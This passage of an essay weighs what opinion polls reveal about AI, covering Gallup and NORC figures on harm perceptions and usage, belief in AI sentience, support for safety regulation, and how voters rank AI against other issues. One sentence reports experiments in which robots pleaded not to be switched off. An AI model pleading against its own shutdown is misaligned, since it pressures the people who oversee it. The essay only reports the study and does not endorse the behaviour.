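People's opinions of AI have so far been a poor guide to whether they use it. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026, according to Gallup. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that daily personal use among all adults rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used AI fell from 51% to 38%. People can think AI is harmful and use it without being hypocrites, just as someone can think cars have made cities worse and still drive to work because everyone else does.

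Answers about sentient AI are even harder to turn into predictions, because people may never agree that an AI is sentient. In 2024, only 17% of Americans thought any AI was sentient, so at most 17% could have thought that an existing AI qualified for the rights they would give a sentient one. A company that profits from a machine would also have a strong incentive to deny that the machine could feel. In the experiments with pleading robots, most people switched the robot off even though they had almost nothing to lose by sparing it.

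Poll questions are better evidence of support for regulating AI when they mention a drawback. Quinnipiac asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes. But many respondents already wanted slower development, so they may not have seen this as a drawback. A question that mentioned higher prices or losing a job would be a stricter test of support.

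Voters also have to care more about AI than about other issues before their views on it decide an election. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, but still rank it below inflation and the economy. A candidate who promised to ban superintelligence could lose to one who promised cheaper groceries, even if most voters supported the ban.
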